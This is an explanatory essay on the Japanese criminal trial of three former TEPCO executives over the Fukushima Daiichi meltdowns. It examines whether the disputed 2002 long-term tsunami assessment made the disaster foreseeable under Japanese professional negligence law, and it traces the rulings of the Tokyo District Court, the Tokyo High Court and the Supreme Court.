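# When a contested scientific warning establishes foreseeability in Japanese negligence law

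## The earthquake assessment of 2002 and the charges against TEPCO's executives

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) on the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. In July 2002, a government body had published an assessment that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, including the stretch facing Fukushima. Specialists disagreed about the assessment from the beginning. In 2008, TEPCO obtained a calculation, based on the assessment, in which the sea rose to more than 15 metres at the plant. After the disaster, three former TEPCO executives stood trial for negligence in the only criminal trial over the accident, according to Newsday (2025). The outcome depended on whether a warning that experts disputed had made the disaster foreseeable.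 The trial court acquitted the executives, and two higher courts upheld the acquittal.

### Negligence as a crime

Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to kill or injure someone by neglecting the care that one's occupation demands. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, according to Wikipedia's *Murder in Japanese law*, whereas ordinary negligence that causes a death carries only a fine.

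To prove the crime, the prosecution must establish two things beyond reasonable doubt in addition to the harm itself. The first is foreseeability, which means that a person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. The second is a duty to avoid the result, which means that some specific measure would have prevented the harm and that the defendant was bound to take it.

Suppose the manager of a public swimming pool sees that the grille over a suction pipe has come loose. Anyone who runs a pool knows that the pipe could trap a child, so the harm is foreseeable. The manager can also prevent it by clearing the water until someone has bolted the grille back on. A manager who does nothing, and lets a child drown, is negligent. But if the grille looked sound and gave way because of a flaw inside the metal, the manager could not have anticipated the death and has not committed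 the crime. A manager who saw the grille come loose seconds before the child swam past has not committed it either, because there was no time to act.

The hard cases lie in between. A swimmer says the grille might be loose, but a plumber who looked at it last month thinks it is fine. Sending someone to check takes five minutes, and most people would expect the manager to do that on the swimmer's word. Fewer would expect the manager to close the pool for the whole summer. The criminal courts in the TEPCO case linked the two parts of negligence in this way. In *Case of Professional Negligence Causing Death and Injury* (2023), the Tokyo High Court held that one can assess foreseeability only in relation to the particular measure the defendant allegedly failed to take.

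People far from the scene can be convicted of criminal negligence. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a health ministry official over blood products contaminated with HIV. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015), the official had a duty to take the necessary measures, which could include consulting other parts of the ministry and encouraging the parties concerned to act, but let the sale and use of the products continue. Company heads can face the same charge. Funayama's *Criminal Negligence of Company Heads Responsible for Transport Safety* discusses a ski-tour bus that gathered speed on a mountain descent in January 2016, missed a bend and fell from the road, killing 15 people. In June 2023 the Nagano District Court convicted the bus company's president and its operations manager, both of whom appealed. The Fukushima case differs because the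 danger itself was a matter of scientific opinion, whereas everyone knows that a speeding bus may leave a mountain road.

### The long-term assessment

Off north-eastern Japan, the Pacific plate slides under the plate that carries Honshu, the country's main island. It begins its descent at the Japan Trench, and most of the region's great earthquakes occur on the boundary between the two plates.

After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, parliament passed a law under which the government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, or Earthquake Headquarters. Japan's science ministry (2017) describes it as a special organ of government headed by the science minister, with the top civil servants of the ministries concerned as members. One of them came from the economy ministry, which was also responsible for nuclear power. Under them, an Earthquake Research Committee of officials and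 academics collects and evaluates findings from government agencies and universities.

On 31 July 2002 that committee issued the document at the centre of the case, the Earthquake Headquarters' *Long-Term Assessment of Seismic Activity from off Sanriku to off Boso* (2002). Sanriku is the coast north of Fukushima, and Boso is the peninsula east of Tokyo. The assessment covered several kinds of earthquake between the two, but the passage that mattered later concerned tsunami earthquakes. In these, the fault slips more slowly than usual, so people on land may feel little, but the tsunami is far larger than the shaking would suggest. The best-known example struck off Sanriku in 1896 and killed about 22,000 people.

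The committee treated the whole strip beside the trench, about 800 km long and 70 km wide, as a single zone. It wrote that a tsunami earthquake like that of 1896 could occur anywhere in the zone, with a magnitude of about 8.2 on a scale based on the height of the waves instead of the strength of the shaking. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20%.

The committee derived the 20% from the three such earthquakes it counted in the zone in about 400 years (1611, 1677 and 1896), an average of one every 133 years. It assumed that such earthquakes occur at random at that average rate (a Poisson process), so the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/133). This gives about 20% for 30 years and about 30% for 50. These percentages apply to the trench as a whole. A single earthquake of this type breaks roughly 200 km of the zone, a quarter of its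 length. For any one stretch of 200 km, the average interval is therefore four times as long, about 530 years, and the chance within 30 years is about 6%.

None of the three earthquakes had a known source off Fukushima. The committee reasoned that a similar earthquake might still happen there, or at any other point along the trench, because the plate boundary has the same structure throughout. It found too few past examples to conclude that only the sea off Sanriku produces earthquakes of this type, and it declined to specify where one would happen. Seismologists disputed whether three earthquakes were enough to support this conclusion. The committee also cautioned on the first page that the records of past earthquakes were insufficient, that the probabilities and magnitudes therefore contained errors, and that anyone using them to plan against disasters should bear this in mind.

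### The civil engineers' method

Five months earlier, a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) had drawn a different map of the same sea. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) set out the subcommittee's standard way to determine the height of tsunami that a nuclear plant must withstand. Some earthquake experts worked on both documents.

The civil engineers' method starts with the past tsunamis that affected the site most. An engineer looks for a fault model (a rectangle of given length, width, depth, tilt and slip) whose simulated waves match the heights the real waves reached on the coast. The engineer then defines a standard fault model for each region of the sea where a damaging earthquake might start. This model has to be at least as strong as the one that accounts for the largest tsunami on record there. Next, the engineer varies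 the uncertain features of the fault within reasonable limits, runs the simulation many times, and keeps the run that brings the highest water to the plant. That result plus high tide is the design height. It has to exceed every historical tsunami at the site, and the subcommittee found that on average it was twice as high.

The method therefore allowed generously for uncertainty about how an earthquake might unfold, but much less for uncertainty about where it might occur. The subcommittee drew eight source regions along the Japan Trench and the southern part of the neighbouring Kuril Trench, each based on a past earthquake. Its two models for tsunami earthquakes were those of 1896, off Sanriku, and 1677, off Boso. It placed no source along the trench between them, off Fukushima and the prefecture of Ibaraki to its south. The Tokyo High Court explained that no earthquake there had produced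 a tsunami in the past 400 years, so there were no reliable wave heights from which to build a model. The subcommittee did include a source off Fukushima modelled on the earthquakes of 1938, but with a magnitude of no more than 7.9.

The method gave a highest water level of 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi. (This and the other water levels are heights above the datum of the local harbour, Onahama.) The engineers were criticised after the disaster, and the JSCE (2016) acknowledged that the plant's assumed tsunami height had been based on its method.

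### The 2008 calculation

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guidelines on earthquake safety for reactors. A plant now had to keep its safety functions even in a tsunami that was extremely rare but that one could appropriately assume might come during the plant's working life. That month the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked the power companies to re-examine their existing plants against the new guidelines and report the results. In this seismic safety review, TEPCO had to decide whether to consider a tsunami from an earthquake like the one in the long-term assessment.

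In January 2008 TEPCO's civil engineering group commissioned an affiliated firm to calculate how high the water would rise if a tsunami earthquake occurred off Fukushima. Relying on the long-term assessment, the firm took the fault model for the 1896 earthquake, with a magnitude of 8.3, and placed it in the sea from Miyagi, the prefecture north of Fukushima, down to Boso. The civil engineers' method had placed no fault in the trench off Fukushima, but the firm followed that method in varying the details of the fault to find the worst case.

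In March 2008 it reported a tsunami height of 15.707 metres at the southern side of the site, nearly three times the earlier figure. In April it added that if TEPCO built a vertical wall around the main buildings, the water would rise to 19.933 metres against the wall.

The figure's three decimal places can make it look more certain than it is. It is the highest result from a large set of simulations, all of which assume that a copy of the 1896 earthquake strikes farther south, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is. The water also would not have stood at 15.7 metres everywhere. An investigation report cited by the Tokyo High Court put the simulated depth, assuming no defences, at about one metre at the main points of the turbine buildings of reactors 1 to 3.

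One metre still mattered because of the plant's layout. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the harbour datum, on what the courts called the 10-metre ground. The emergency pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood outdoors on ground at 4 metres, and emergency power equipment was inside the turbine buildings. A tsunami higher than 10 metres could enter the main buildings and knock out normal and emergency power together, while a lower one would leave those buildings dry.

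A reactor without power remains dangerous even after it has shut down, because its fuel keeps giving off heat. If nothing cools the fuel, the water level in the reactor vessel falls and exposes it. The fuel's metal casing then reacts chemically and releases large amounts of hydrogen, which can explode and open the building to the air. In the criminal case, the foreseeability question was therefore whether the executives could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground.

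### 11 March 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2.46 p.m., about 180 km from the plant. Six of the zones that the Earthquake Headquarters had treated separately broke together, over an area more than 400 km long and 200 km wide. Neither group had described such an earthquake in 2002. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake has roughly eleven times the seismic moment, a measure of physical size, of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake.

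Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Diesel generators took over the power supply and the cooling systems started. The first wave arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake, and the second about ten minutes later. The second wave came over the breakwater and flooded all of the 10-metre ground, reaching a level of between 11.5 and 15.5 metres across most of it. The generators stopped within two or three minutes. Battery power soon failed too, and the three reactors lost their cooling.

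Hydrogen explosions blew apart the reactor 1 building on the afternoon of 12 March and the reactor 3 building on the morning of 14 March. More than 160,000 people left the surrounding area, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

### The charge and the rulings

In June 2012, 1,324 residents of Fukushima filed a criminal complaint against 33 TEPCO executives and government officials, according to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020), an article on the prosecution. The same article reports that public prosecutors declined to charge any of the executives fifteen months later, but that panels of citizens overruled them and forced the indictment of three men. Court-appointed lawyers, known as the appointed attorneys, conducted the prosecution in place of the public prosecutors.

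Tsunehisa Katsumata became TEPCO's president in October 2002 and its chairman in June 2008. Ichiro Takekuro led the nuclear division from 2005, became a vice president in 2007 and moved to the senior advisory post of fellow in 2010. Sakae Muto was deputy head of the division from 2005 and became its head and a vice president of the company in 2010.

The Supreme Court's *Case of Professional Negligence Causing Death and Injury* (2025) summarises the indictment, which accused the three of causing 44 deaths and 13 injuries. The explosion at reactor 1 injured three people and the one at reactor 3 injured ten. Forty-three people died because the accident forced them into an evacuation with long journeys and waits, and one hospital patient died after the medical staff had to leave and treatment stopped. None of these deaths came from radiation. Most of the dead were old or already ill.

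According to the charge, the executives could have foreseen that a tsunami would rise above the plant's 10-metre ground level and cut off its power, had a duty to take protective measures, and carelessly kept the plant running without them. The appointed attorneys named the measures: a sea wall, barriers to keep water out of the buildings, watertight doors for the rooms with vital equipment, and backup cooling equipment on high ground. They argued that TEPCO should have shut the reactors down until all of these were ready. They did not claim that the company could have finished the works before March 2011, so the courts asked whether the executives had enough warning to be obliged to order a shutdown.

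The trial opened in June 2017, and the appointed attorneys asked for five-year sentences, the maximum. They lost at every level, mainly because the judges found that the long-term assessment had not shown that a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground level was a realistic enough prospect. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him, so the last ruling concerned only Takekuro and Muto.

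| Date | Court | Ruling | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Not guilty | Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto |
| 18 January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Appeals dismissed, acquittals upheld | Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto |
| 5 March 2025 | Supreme Court | Final appeals dismissed unanimously, acquittals final | Takekuro, Muto |

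## Why the criminal courts held that the assessment was not enough

The trial judges acquitted the three executives because they thought the grounds for expecting a tsunami above the 10-metre ground were too weak to support a criminal duty. According to the Tokyo High Court's (2023) summary of the first ruling, the judges accepted that all three had information pointing to such a tsunami. Muto and Takekuro knew the result of the 2008 calculation, and Katsumata knew at least that someone held the view that such a tsunami could come. The judges therefore found it hard to say that the executives could not have foreseen it at all, and no court in the case held that it had been unimaginable. The dispute is about how strong the grounds for fearing a tsunami must be before it is a crime not to act on them.

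### The test in each court

The Tokyo District Court required grounds that were reliable and concrete enough for a person to reasonably predict the tsunami with the knowledge of the time. A warning fails this test if it is badly founded, such as a fortune-teller's date for the next earthquake, or too general to act on, such as the remark that Japan has large tsunamis. The court had reasonable doubts about both the reliability and the concreteness of the long-term assessment. It also found that none of the executives had believed the assessment was well grounded. Muto and Takekuro had heard from their own staff that it was not, and Katsumata did not know its contents.

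The High Court upheld the acquittals but put the test differently. It asked whether the assessment was information that would make the people who build and run nuclear plants recognise a realistic possibility (*genjitsuteki na kanosei*) of a tsunami above the 10-metre ground. The court assumed that these people had the knowledge and understanding needed to run a plant safely. It concluded that the prosecution had not proved that the assessment would make even such people recognise that possibility.

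The new wording also cleared up a misunderstanding. The trial judges had called the assessment unreliable, which could be taken to mean that some of Japan's leading seismologists were not to be trusted. The High Court said the question was whether the assessment's content was backed by enough reasoning and data to make it a crime not to have foreseen the disaster from it, not whether the seismologists were trustworthy.

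Neither court said how probable an event had to be to count as "realistic". The assessment implied a chance of about 6% in 30 years for any one stretch of the trench, which many people would call a realistic possibility where a nuclear plant is concerned. On the High Court's reasoning, however, that figure was only as reliable as the premise that the whole trench behaves alike, which the court thought was poorly supported.

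The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) had a narrower task. Article 405 of the Code of Criminal Procedure limits final appeals to breaches of the constitution and conflicts with precedent, and the justices held that the appointed attorneys had alleged only errors of ordinary law and of fact. The justices could have stopped there, but they chose to examine the case on their own authority. In such a review, they ask whether the lower court's findings offend against logic or common experience, not whether they would have convicted. A finding that a witness had recognised a stranger's face from 300 metres on a moonless night, for instance, would fail this test. The justices found it difficult to regard the High Court's ruling as irrational. They cited the lack of positive support for the assessment, its low confidence rating, and evidence that regulators and local governments had not fully adopted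 it.

The decision is a more limited precedent than its outcome suggests. The justices did not hold that a disputed scientific warning can never make harm foreseeable. On the evidence, they checked only whether the lower courts had reasoned acceptably, so they would not necessarily have overturned a conviction. On the law, however, they stated that the charge presupposed awareness of a realistic possibility, and they approved the High Court's ruling "including its legal assessment". A later court can therefore accept the High Court's approach and still reach a different result on a better-supported warning. One justice, Koichi Kusano, thought that even on the facts of this case, a different charge, based on a failure to report the 2008 calculation, might have been arguable.

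### Why a shutdown required stronger grounds

The High Court held that because stopping a nuclear plant is a serious step, TEPCO's executives could have a duty to take it only if the tsunami was correspondingly foreseeable. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, Fukushima Daiichi produced a substantial share of it, and a shortage could put lives at risk, so the company could not shut the plant on vague grounds. The District Court also reasoned that, without an accident or a government order, TEPCO would have had to give concrete reasons for a shutdown to its own staff, the local governments, the ministries and the neighbouring utility, Tohoku Electric Power, and win their consent.

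The appointed attorneys tried to lower this standard on appeal by arguing that foreseeability sufficient to require a sea wall should be sufficient to require any measure, including a shutdown, since a plant that needs a wall and lacks one should not be running. The High Court replied that they had built their case around a shutdown and had not proved that the other measures would have worked. It relied on the principle that negligence law cannot require anyone to prevent a greater danger than they could foresee. At most, TEPCO could have prepared for the tsunami in the 2008 calculation. That water came mainly over the southern side of the site, so a wall designed to stop it would have left the seaward side of the reactor buildings unprotected. The 2011 tsunami came from the east and hit that side directly. According to simulations in evidence, even with the southern defences in place, the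 water would have been roughly four to five metres deep or more at the turbine buildings of reactors 1 to 3, compared with about one metre in the 2008 scenario with no defences.

The High Court also concluded from this that the attorneys were in effect demanding that TEPCO stop the reactors while it built defences that would not have prevented the accident. This is a strong answer to the claim about walls and watertight doors, but it is less convincing about the shutdown, because reactors that had already been idle for months on 11 March might have been safe however badly the new walls performed. The acquittals therefore depend much more on whether the executives had sufficient warning than on whether the walls would have held.

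### How safe the law required the plant to be

The appointed attorneys argued that the public expects absolute safety from nuclear power and that the courts should hold the executives to that expectation. The District Court also started from society's view of reactor safety, but held that a court could find that view only in the statutes and in the official guidelines and review standards that supplemented them. The judges read these rules as requiring an operator to secure the plant against natural disasters that were reasonably predictable from the latest scientific and professional knowledge. In their reading, the rules did not require a guarantee, or anything close to one, that radioactive material would never escape.

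The judges gave a practical reason for this reading: scientists do not fully understand how tsunamis arise and cannot predict them precisely. If the grave consequences meant that an operator had to prepare for every conceivable tsunami, they reasoned, nobody could run a nuclear plant, even though the law expressly permitted it. The High Court reasoned similarly that, because Japan had chosen to secure nuclear safety through legislation and administration, the actions of the regulator and of other companies under the same rules were important evidence of the level of safety required.

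This approach is fair to defendants in one respect, because executives can look up a guideline, unlike the public mood. But it makes the criminal standard depend partly on the regulator's diligence. If the regulator is slow to react to new science and the companies wait for the regulator, their shared inaction becomes evidence that inaction was acceptable. However, the courts did not treat official practice as conclusive, and the rules were fairly demanding, since the 2006 guidelines covered even extremely rare tsunamis. Whether the guidelines required TEPCO to assume a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima depended, again, on how well founded the assessment was.

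### Support for an event and failure to exclude it

The High Court began by conceding that the assessment had a weight nobody could overlook, because a government body had issued it after many specialists had deliberated. The court added that people responsible for a nuclear plant should have examined it carefully, using their own engineers and their contacts among seismologists.

But a committee's standing is only a reason to study its assessment closely. Whether the assessment persuades a careful reader depends on its content. The High Court found that the assessment's reasons for its conclusion about the zone beside the trench were not clear enough to be generally persuasive, and that it cited no research that supplied them. The committee appeared to have combined places where past earthquakes supported the forecast with places where it could say only that an earthquake could not be ruled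 out.

Much of the judgment depends on this distinction. Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and finds cracks in a main girder. The engineer has positive support for the fear that the bridge will collapse. Now suppose a second engineer is asked about a bridge that has no inspection records, after a bridge of the same design collapsed in another city. The second engineer can say that a collapse cannot be ruled out, and may be right to order an inspection. Few people would close the bridge for years on that basis, because the statement mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the bridge. The committee's reasoning about Fukushima resembled the second engineer's, because it relied on a shared plate structure and not on any past earthquake there.

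The distinction also helps explain why the High Court gave little weight to the absence of open criticism. The appointed attorneys pointed out that no seismologist had clearly criticized the assessment in the committees or the learned societies. The court answered that the committee appeared only to have declined to rule out an earthquake, so the lack of criticism did not make its view a basis for foreseeing one. A specialist may leave such a modest claim unchallenged without believing that the earthquake will happen.

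The High Court's distinction between the assessment and the civil engineers' method is less clear than its judgment suggests. The engineers' method, which the courts treated as the dependable way to set a design height, was meant to cover tsunamis from earthquakes near the plate boundary whose future occurrence "cannot be denied". Read literally, that could include a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Because the engineers had placed their sources where past earthquakes had occurred, the High Court took the

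 words to mean earthquakes that one could regard as fairly certain to happen. This reading fits the engineers' map, which left the stretch off Fukushima blank. Even so, the court took nearly the same phrase as a sign of solid grounds in the engineers' method and of weak grounds in the assessment, based on its reading of the context in each.

The 2008 calculation did not make the assessment sufficient either. The civil engineers had designed their method to handle uncertainty about how a well-documented source would break, but in 2008 the firm applied it to a source whose presence off Fukushima was in doubt. The firm assumed the source was there and searched for the worst way it could break. According to the High Court, this amplified a different kind of uncertainty from the one the method was designed to handle. The two groups' maps of the sea were also incompatible, and the court thought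 it unreasonable to expect a plant operator to see their documents as parts of a single calculation.

Besides the reasoning in the assessment itself, the criminal courts weighed these matters:

1. The confidence rating that the Earthquake Headquarters gave its own forecast.
2. Whether the forecast fitted what seismologists generally believed at the time.
3. Whether national and local disaster planners had adopted it.
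4. How NISA and its technical advisers treated it.
5. Whether other electricity companies had stopped reactors because of it.
6. Whether anyone inside or outside TEPCO had called for a shutdown.
7. How likely a tsunami above the 10-metre ground was, according to TEPCO's probability studies.
8. Whether any other research had made such a tsunami a realistic possibility.
9. What each executive knew, and what his staff had told him about it.

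### Who had to prove what

In December 2008, TEPCO's engineers consulted a member of the Earthquake Research Committee who also sat on the civil engineers' subcommittee. He told them the company would need positive evidence to disregard the assessment. The appointed attorneys argued similarly that the judges should accept an official assessment as reliable unless some special circumstance cast doubt on it.

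The High Court refused to adopt the attorneys' rule in a criminal trial because it would have reversed the burden of proof. To escape conviction, the executives would have had to show what was wrong with the assessment. In practice, this could have meant proving that tsunami earthquakes do not happen off Fukushima, which nobody could have done. The rule may still be sensible for an engineer deciding what to build.

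The burden of proof affects what the acquittals mean. The High Court found a remaining doubt about whether the assessment was well enough grounded to oblige operators to act. It did not find that the assessment was wrong, or that the executives had been right to doubt it as a matter of seismology. When specialists disagree and the evidence does not settle the matter, the defendants get the benefit of the doubt because the prosecution must prove guilt. The same disagreement might well justify a regulator in ordering precautions, because a regulator does not need to prove anyone's guilt.

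The attorneys also pointed out that a large tsunami did come, and that when the Earthquake Headquarters revised the assessment in 2019, it still held that a tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. The High Court rejected this argument, reasoning that a partial match with later events does not give a forecast grounds it lacked when people had to decide whether to rely on it. The court also observed that the 2019 edition still described the mechanism of tsunami earthquakes as poorly understood, which in its view showed the limits of the 2002 edition.

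### No duty to find out more

The appointed attorneys argued that failing to ask questions about an alarming but doubtful report could itself be negligence, because asking can often resolve the doubt. They said that once the executives had referred the assessment to the civil engineers for study, the executives should have followed the work and gathered what information they could.

The District Court found that further enquiries would not have produced well-grounded knowledge of the danger, because in March 2011 the civil engineers had still not settled on a source or a method of calculation. It also held that senior executives in a company as large as TEPCO, with specialised departments, could generally rely on what those departments reported to them. The judges saw no sign that these three had neglected to inform themselves.

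The High Court considered that Muto had scrutinised the assessment as much as his position required. He had questioned his staff about its grounds and, in July 2008, had ordered that the company commission a study from the civil engineers. In the court's view, requiring more would have meant requiring TEPCO to find support that the Earthquake Headquarters had not offered for the assessment, and to work out how to use it in tsunami design before the specialists had done so. The prosecution had also failed to show, without relying on hindsight, specifically how further enquiries would have led to the accident being prevented.

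This is persuasive about new science, since a utility executive can hardly be guilty of failing to resolve a dispute among seismologists, but less so about keeping track of a study that the company had itself commissioned. The attorneys argued that by December 2010 the civil engineers had in effect agreed to place a source off Fukushima modelled on the 1677 earthquake. TEPCO had held a calculation for a source of that type since August 2008, and it gave a tsunami of 13.552 metres, still well above the 10-metre ground. The High Court answered that this calculation had technical defects too, and that nobody had proved that defences based on it would have averted the accident. The second point concerns the defences and does not explain why an executive who had asked for a study had no need to ask how it was going.

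### Maeda's defence of the rulings

Masahide Maeda, an emeritus professor at Tokyo Metropolitan University, has defended the rulings in two commentaries for the legal publisher Westlaw Japan. In *Criminal Appeal over the TEPCO Nuclear Accident*, Maeda (2023) argued that judges in negligence cases weigh the social value of the activity, the gravity of the harm it may cause, how foreseeable that harm is, and how demanding a precaution the public expects. There is no formula for combining these factors, and the balance shifts with public attitudes. Maeda thinks academic theories of negligence have mostly described these shifts after the fact.

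The social value of an activity can excuse a risk that would otherwise be criminal. Maeda cites a 2001 Tokyo District Court ruling on a haemophilia treatment that might carry HIV. The court found no breach of duty in continuing to use the product, because it stopped bleeding well and had few side effects, while the alternatives caused difficulties in treatment and were hard to obtain. The comparable benefit in the TEPCO case is electricity, and a shutdown would have removed one danger but might have created others.

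Maeda mainly criticizes the theory that a feeling of unease is enough to establish foreseeability. The theory came from the Morinaga case, in which a manufacturer sold powdered baby milk containing arsenic and many infants died or fell ill. In 1966 the Takamatsu High Court held that anyone who adds to food a chemical made for another purpose ought to feel some unease, and that this unease was itself foresight of the danger. Scholars built a general theory on the ruling at a time when industrial pollution had made the public less forgiving of companies. But in 1969 the Supreme Court read the ruling more narrowly. It said the lower court had found a specific danger foreseeable, namely that a supplier might deliver a product high in arsenic when the manufacturer had ordered only by the chemical's general name. Maeda writes that the theory is plainly wrong if it means that a nuclear plant must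 stop whenever a specialist points to the slightest danger.

For the same reason, Maeda supports the High Court's refusal to treat foreseeability as a purely scientific matter. Seismologists may be able to estimate the chance of a tsunami, but seismology cannot determine how high that chance must be before failing to shut down a plant deserves punishment. That threshold also depends on how losing power would affect the people who rely on it.

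The gravity of the harm is the hardest of the four considerations for this defence, since few accidents could do more harm than one at a nuclear plant. In *Final Appeal Decision on the TEPCO Nuclear Accident*, Maeda (2025) quotes a textbook by the legal scholar Takuto Yasuda for the view that criminal law should tolerate no risk at all where an accident would cause irreparable harm. Maeda adds that Yasuda does not rule out weighing even for nuclear power. Maeda reads the Supreme Court as having applied its usual approach despite the exceptional hazard. That approach links foreseeability to the measure demanded, as the Court had made explicit in a 2017 decision on a JR West train derailment.

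This describes well what the judges did, but it does less to prove that they were right. A judge who gave more weight to the gravity of a meltdown could go through the same four considerations and convict, and Maeda offers no way to show that this would be a mistake. In 2023 Maeda judged the case to be at the very edge of criminal liability. The deciding factor for Maeda is that in a criminal trial the state has to prove its case before it may punish. A civil court had held in 2022 that the same assessment obliged the executives to order at least stopgap defences, and Maeda accepted that civil and criminal courts could legitimately differ. That particular contrast ended on 6 June 2025, when the Tokyo High Court cancelled the resulting order for the executives to pay TEPCO more than 13 trillion yen, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

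## The case that an official expert assessment was enough

Parliament set up the Earthquake Headquarters because, before the Kobe earthquake, much of what seismologists knew about the danger had not reached the people who could have acted on it. Some specialists will nearly always disagree with the Headquarters' conclusions. If the operator of a nuclear plant may set those conclusions aside for that reason, creating the Headquarters changed little.

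The appointed attorneys based much of their appeal on this idea. They lost, but several civil judges, including a Supreme Court justice, thought the same assessment had been enough to act on.

### A presumption in favour of the state's view

The attorneys told the Tokyo High Court that the Earthquake Headquarters had assessed the danger scientifically, from the three past earthquakes and the shared plate structure, without considering the cost of defences. They argued that the assessment was the unified view of the state even if some experts objected, so a court should start by treating it as reliable and ask only whether special circumstances cast doubt on it.

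There is a practical reason for such a rule. Suppose a national flood service warns a chemical works that the river could reach its storage tanks. The company's engineers find the forecast weakly argued, and a professor they consult agrees. If the company may then leave the tanks as they are, the company that would have to pay for a flood wall also gets to decide whether the forecast was good enough. A presumption takes that decision away from the company unless it can point to something more than ordinary disagreement.

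The attorneys also addressed the circumstances that the defence might call special. They said the committee had added the cautious passage at the front of the assessment only because the Cabinet Office had asked for it on administrative and budgetary grounds. They said the low confidence rating meant only that nobody could say where in the zone the next earthquake would occur. Some seismologists linked tsunami earthquakes to a wedge of soft sediment found mainly in the northern part of the trench, but the attorneys argued that this was a hypothesis that explained only some of these earthquakes.

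The High Court's main reply was that the rule would shift the burden of proof onto the defendants, which is a strong argument in a criminal trial. The judges added that they had to decide what kind of information the assessment was, and that the objections to it were relevant to that decision.

But the attorneys had asked for less than the court's reply implies. Under their rule, the executives would only have had to point to special circumstances that cast doubt on the assessment, not prove that tsunami earthquakes never happen off Fukushima. The committee's own caveats were obvious candidates. Judges who found reasonable doubt in those caveats would probably have found special circumstances in them too, so the presumption might not have changed the verdict.

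### Whether science alone decides

The trial judges had asked how reliable a warning needed to be according to the social conventions of the time. The attorneys objected that reliability is a purely scientific matter, because whether the plate boundary off Fukushima can produce a tsunami earthquake does not depend on what ministries, power companies or the public think.

The High Court gave two answers. First, the prosecution had not proved that specialists accepted the assessment without objection, so it could not settle the matter by appealing to science. Second, science could not determine whether a mere statement that an earthquake could not be ruled out was enough to make someone criminally liable. Maeda defends the second answer, which is hard to dispute.

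The attorneys had a stronger argument about the evidence the courts used. The judges doubted the assessment partly because national and local disaster planners had left it out of their plans. But a planner with a limited budget may prepare only for earthquakes that have happened before, and this choice reveals little about the sea floor. The attorneys argued that the planners had omitted the assessment because they were concerned with general disaster prevention, not nuclear plants. The High Court found no sign of this in the evidence, and added that the Earthquake Headquarters had surely had general disaster prevention in mind too.

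### The apprehension theory

A conviction would have been easier under the apprehension theory (*kigukan-setsu*), which Maeda criticises. Under this theory, it is enough that someone in the defendant's position would have had a well-founded unease that harm might follow, and that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have dispelled it. The defendant does not have to foresee the particular harm or how it would come about.

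Hideo Fujiki, a criminal law scholar at the University of Tokyo, developed the theory around 1970. A company that sells a new chemical cannot foresee an illness that no doctor has yet described. If the law requires it to foresee that illness, the company can never be negligent towards the first victims. Fujiki argued that the company knows it understands little about the chemical, and that this knowledge should be enough to oblige it to run tests.

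Under this theory, the precaution required depends on how strong the unease is. An operator who learns that a government committee's scenario would raise the sea more than five metres above the ground at its reactors has some reason to be uneasy, even if the committee explained its reasoning poorly. That unease might oblige the operator to move a generator uphill or seal some doors, but not necessarily to stop the reactors, which is what the appointed attorneys demanded.

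The theory's best-known success was the Morinaga milk case, in which the Tokushima District Court convicted the factory's production manager on this kind of reasoning at a retrial in 1973. In 1976 the Sapporo High Court rejected the theory in a case about an operation on a small child. A nurse had swapped two cables on an electric scalpel, and the current burned the child's leg so badly that doctors had to amputate it. The court held that a defendant must be able to foresee the specific kind of result and the essential part of the chain of events leading to it, and that vague unease is not enough. It still convicted the nurse, because anyone handling the device could foresee that wrongly connected cables might send a harmful current through the patient, even without understanding the physics.

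Courts have generally followed the Sapporo approach since then. One reason is that criminal punishment implies personal blame, and it is hard to blame people for a harm they could not have imagined. Another is that almost every new drug, aircraft or reactor makes somebody uneasy, so the theory could turn any accident with a new technology into a crime. Its defenders reasonably reply that the unease must be well founded. But that would have left the same question to decide in the TEPCO case, where the judges found that the assessment did not give good enough grounds. The High Court did not mention the theory by name, but its requirement of a realistic possibility leaves little room for it.

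### The claim against the state

Residents whose homes the accident had contaminated sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. The economy minister could order a power company to bring a plant up to the official technical standards, or to stop using it in the meantime. In September 2020 the Sendai High Court held that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level, by having someone calculate what the long-term assessment implied for the site. The court also held that the minister should have acted by the end of 2006, and that the state was liable for the failure to do so.

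On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned this judgment by three votes to one. The official English text is *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State …* (Supreme Court of Japan, 2022). The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the minister had relied on the assessment and issued the order. It concluded that TEPCO would then very probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 calculation, which it called a reasonable estimate "corresponding to the worst scenario imaginable of the time".

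The majority reasoned, as the criminal High Court did seven months later, that such a wall would probably not have kept out the larger tsunami of 2011. The water reached about 5.5 metres around the main buildings, compared with at most about 2.6 metres in the calculation. The majority concluded that a similar accident might well have happened anyway, so the minister's inaction had not been shown to have caused the damage. Lower courts were still following this ruling in 2026.

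The majority resolved the case on causation, so it never decided whether the assessment had made the tsunami foreseeable. Its praise for the 2008 calculation does not answer that question, because the majority took the assessment as given and considered only whether the engineers had worked from it sensibly. The criminal courts asked whether anyone had to accept the assessment in the first place.

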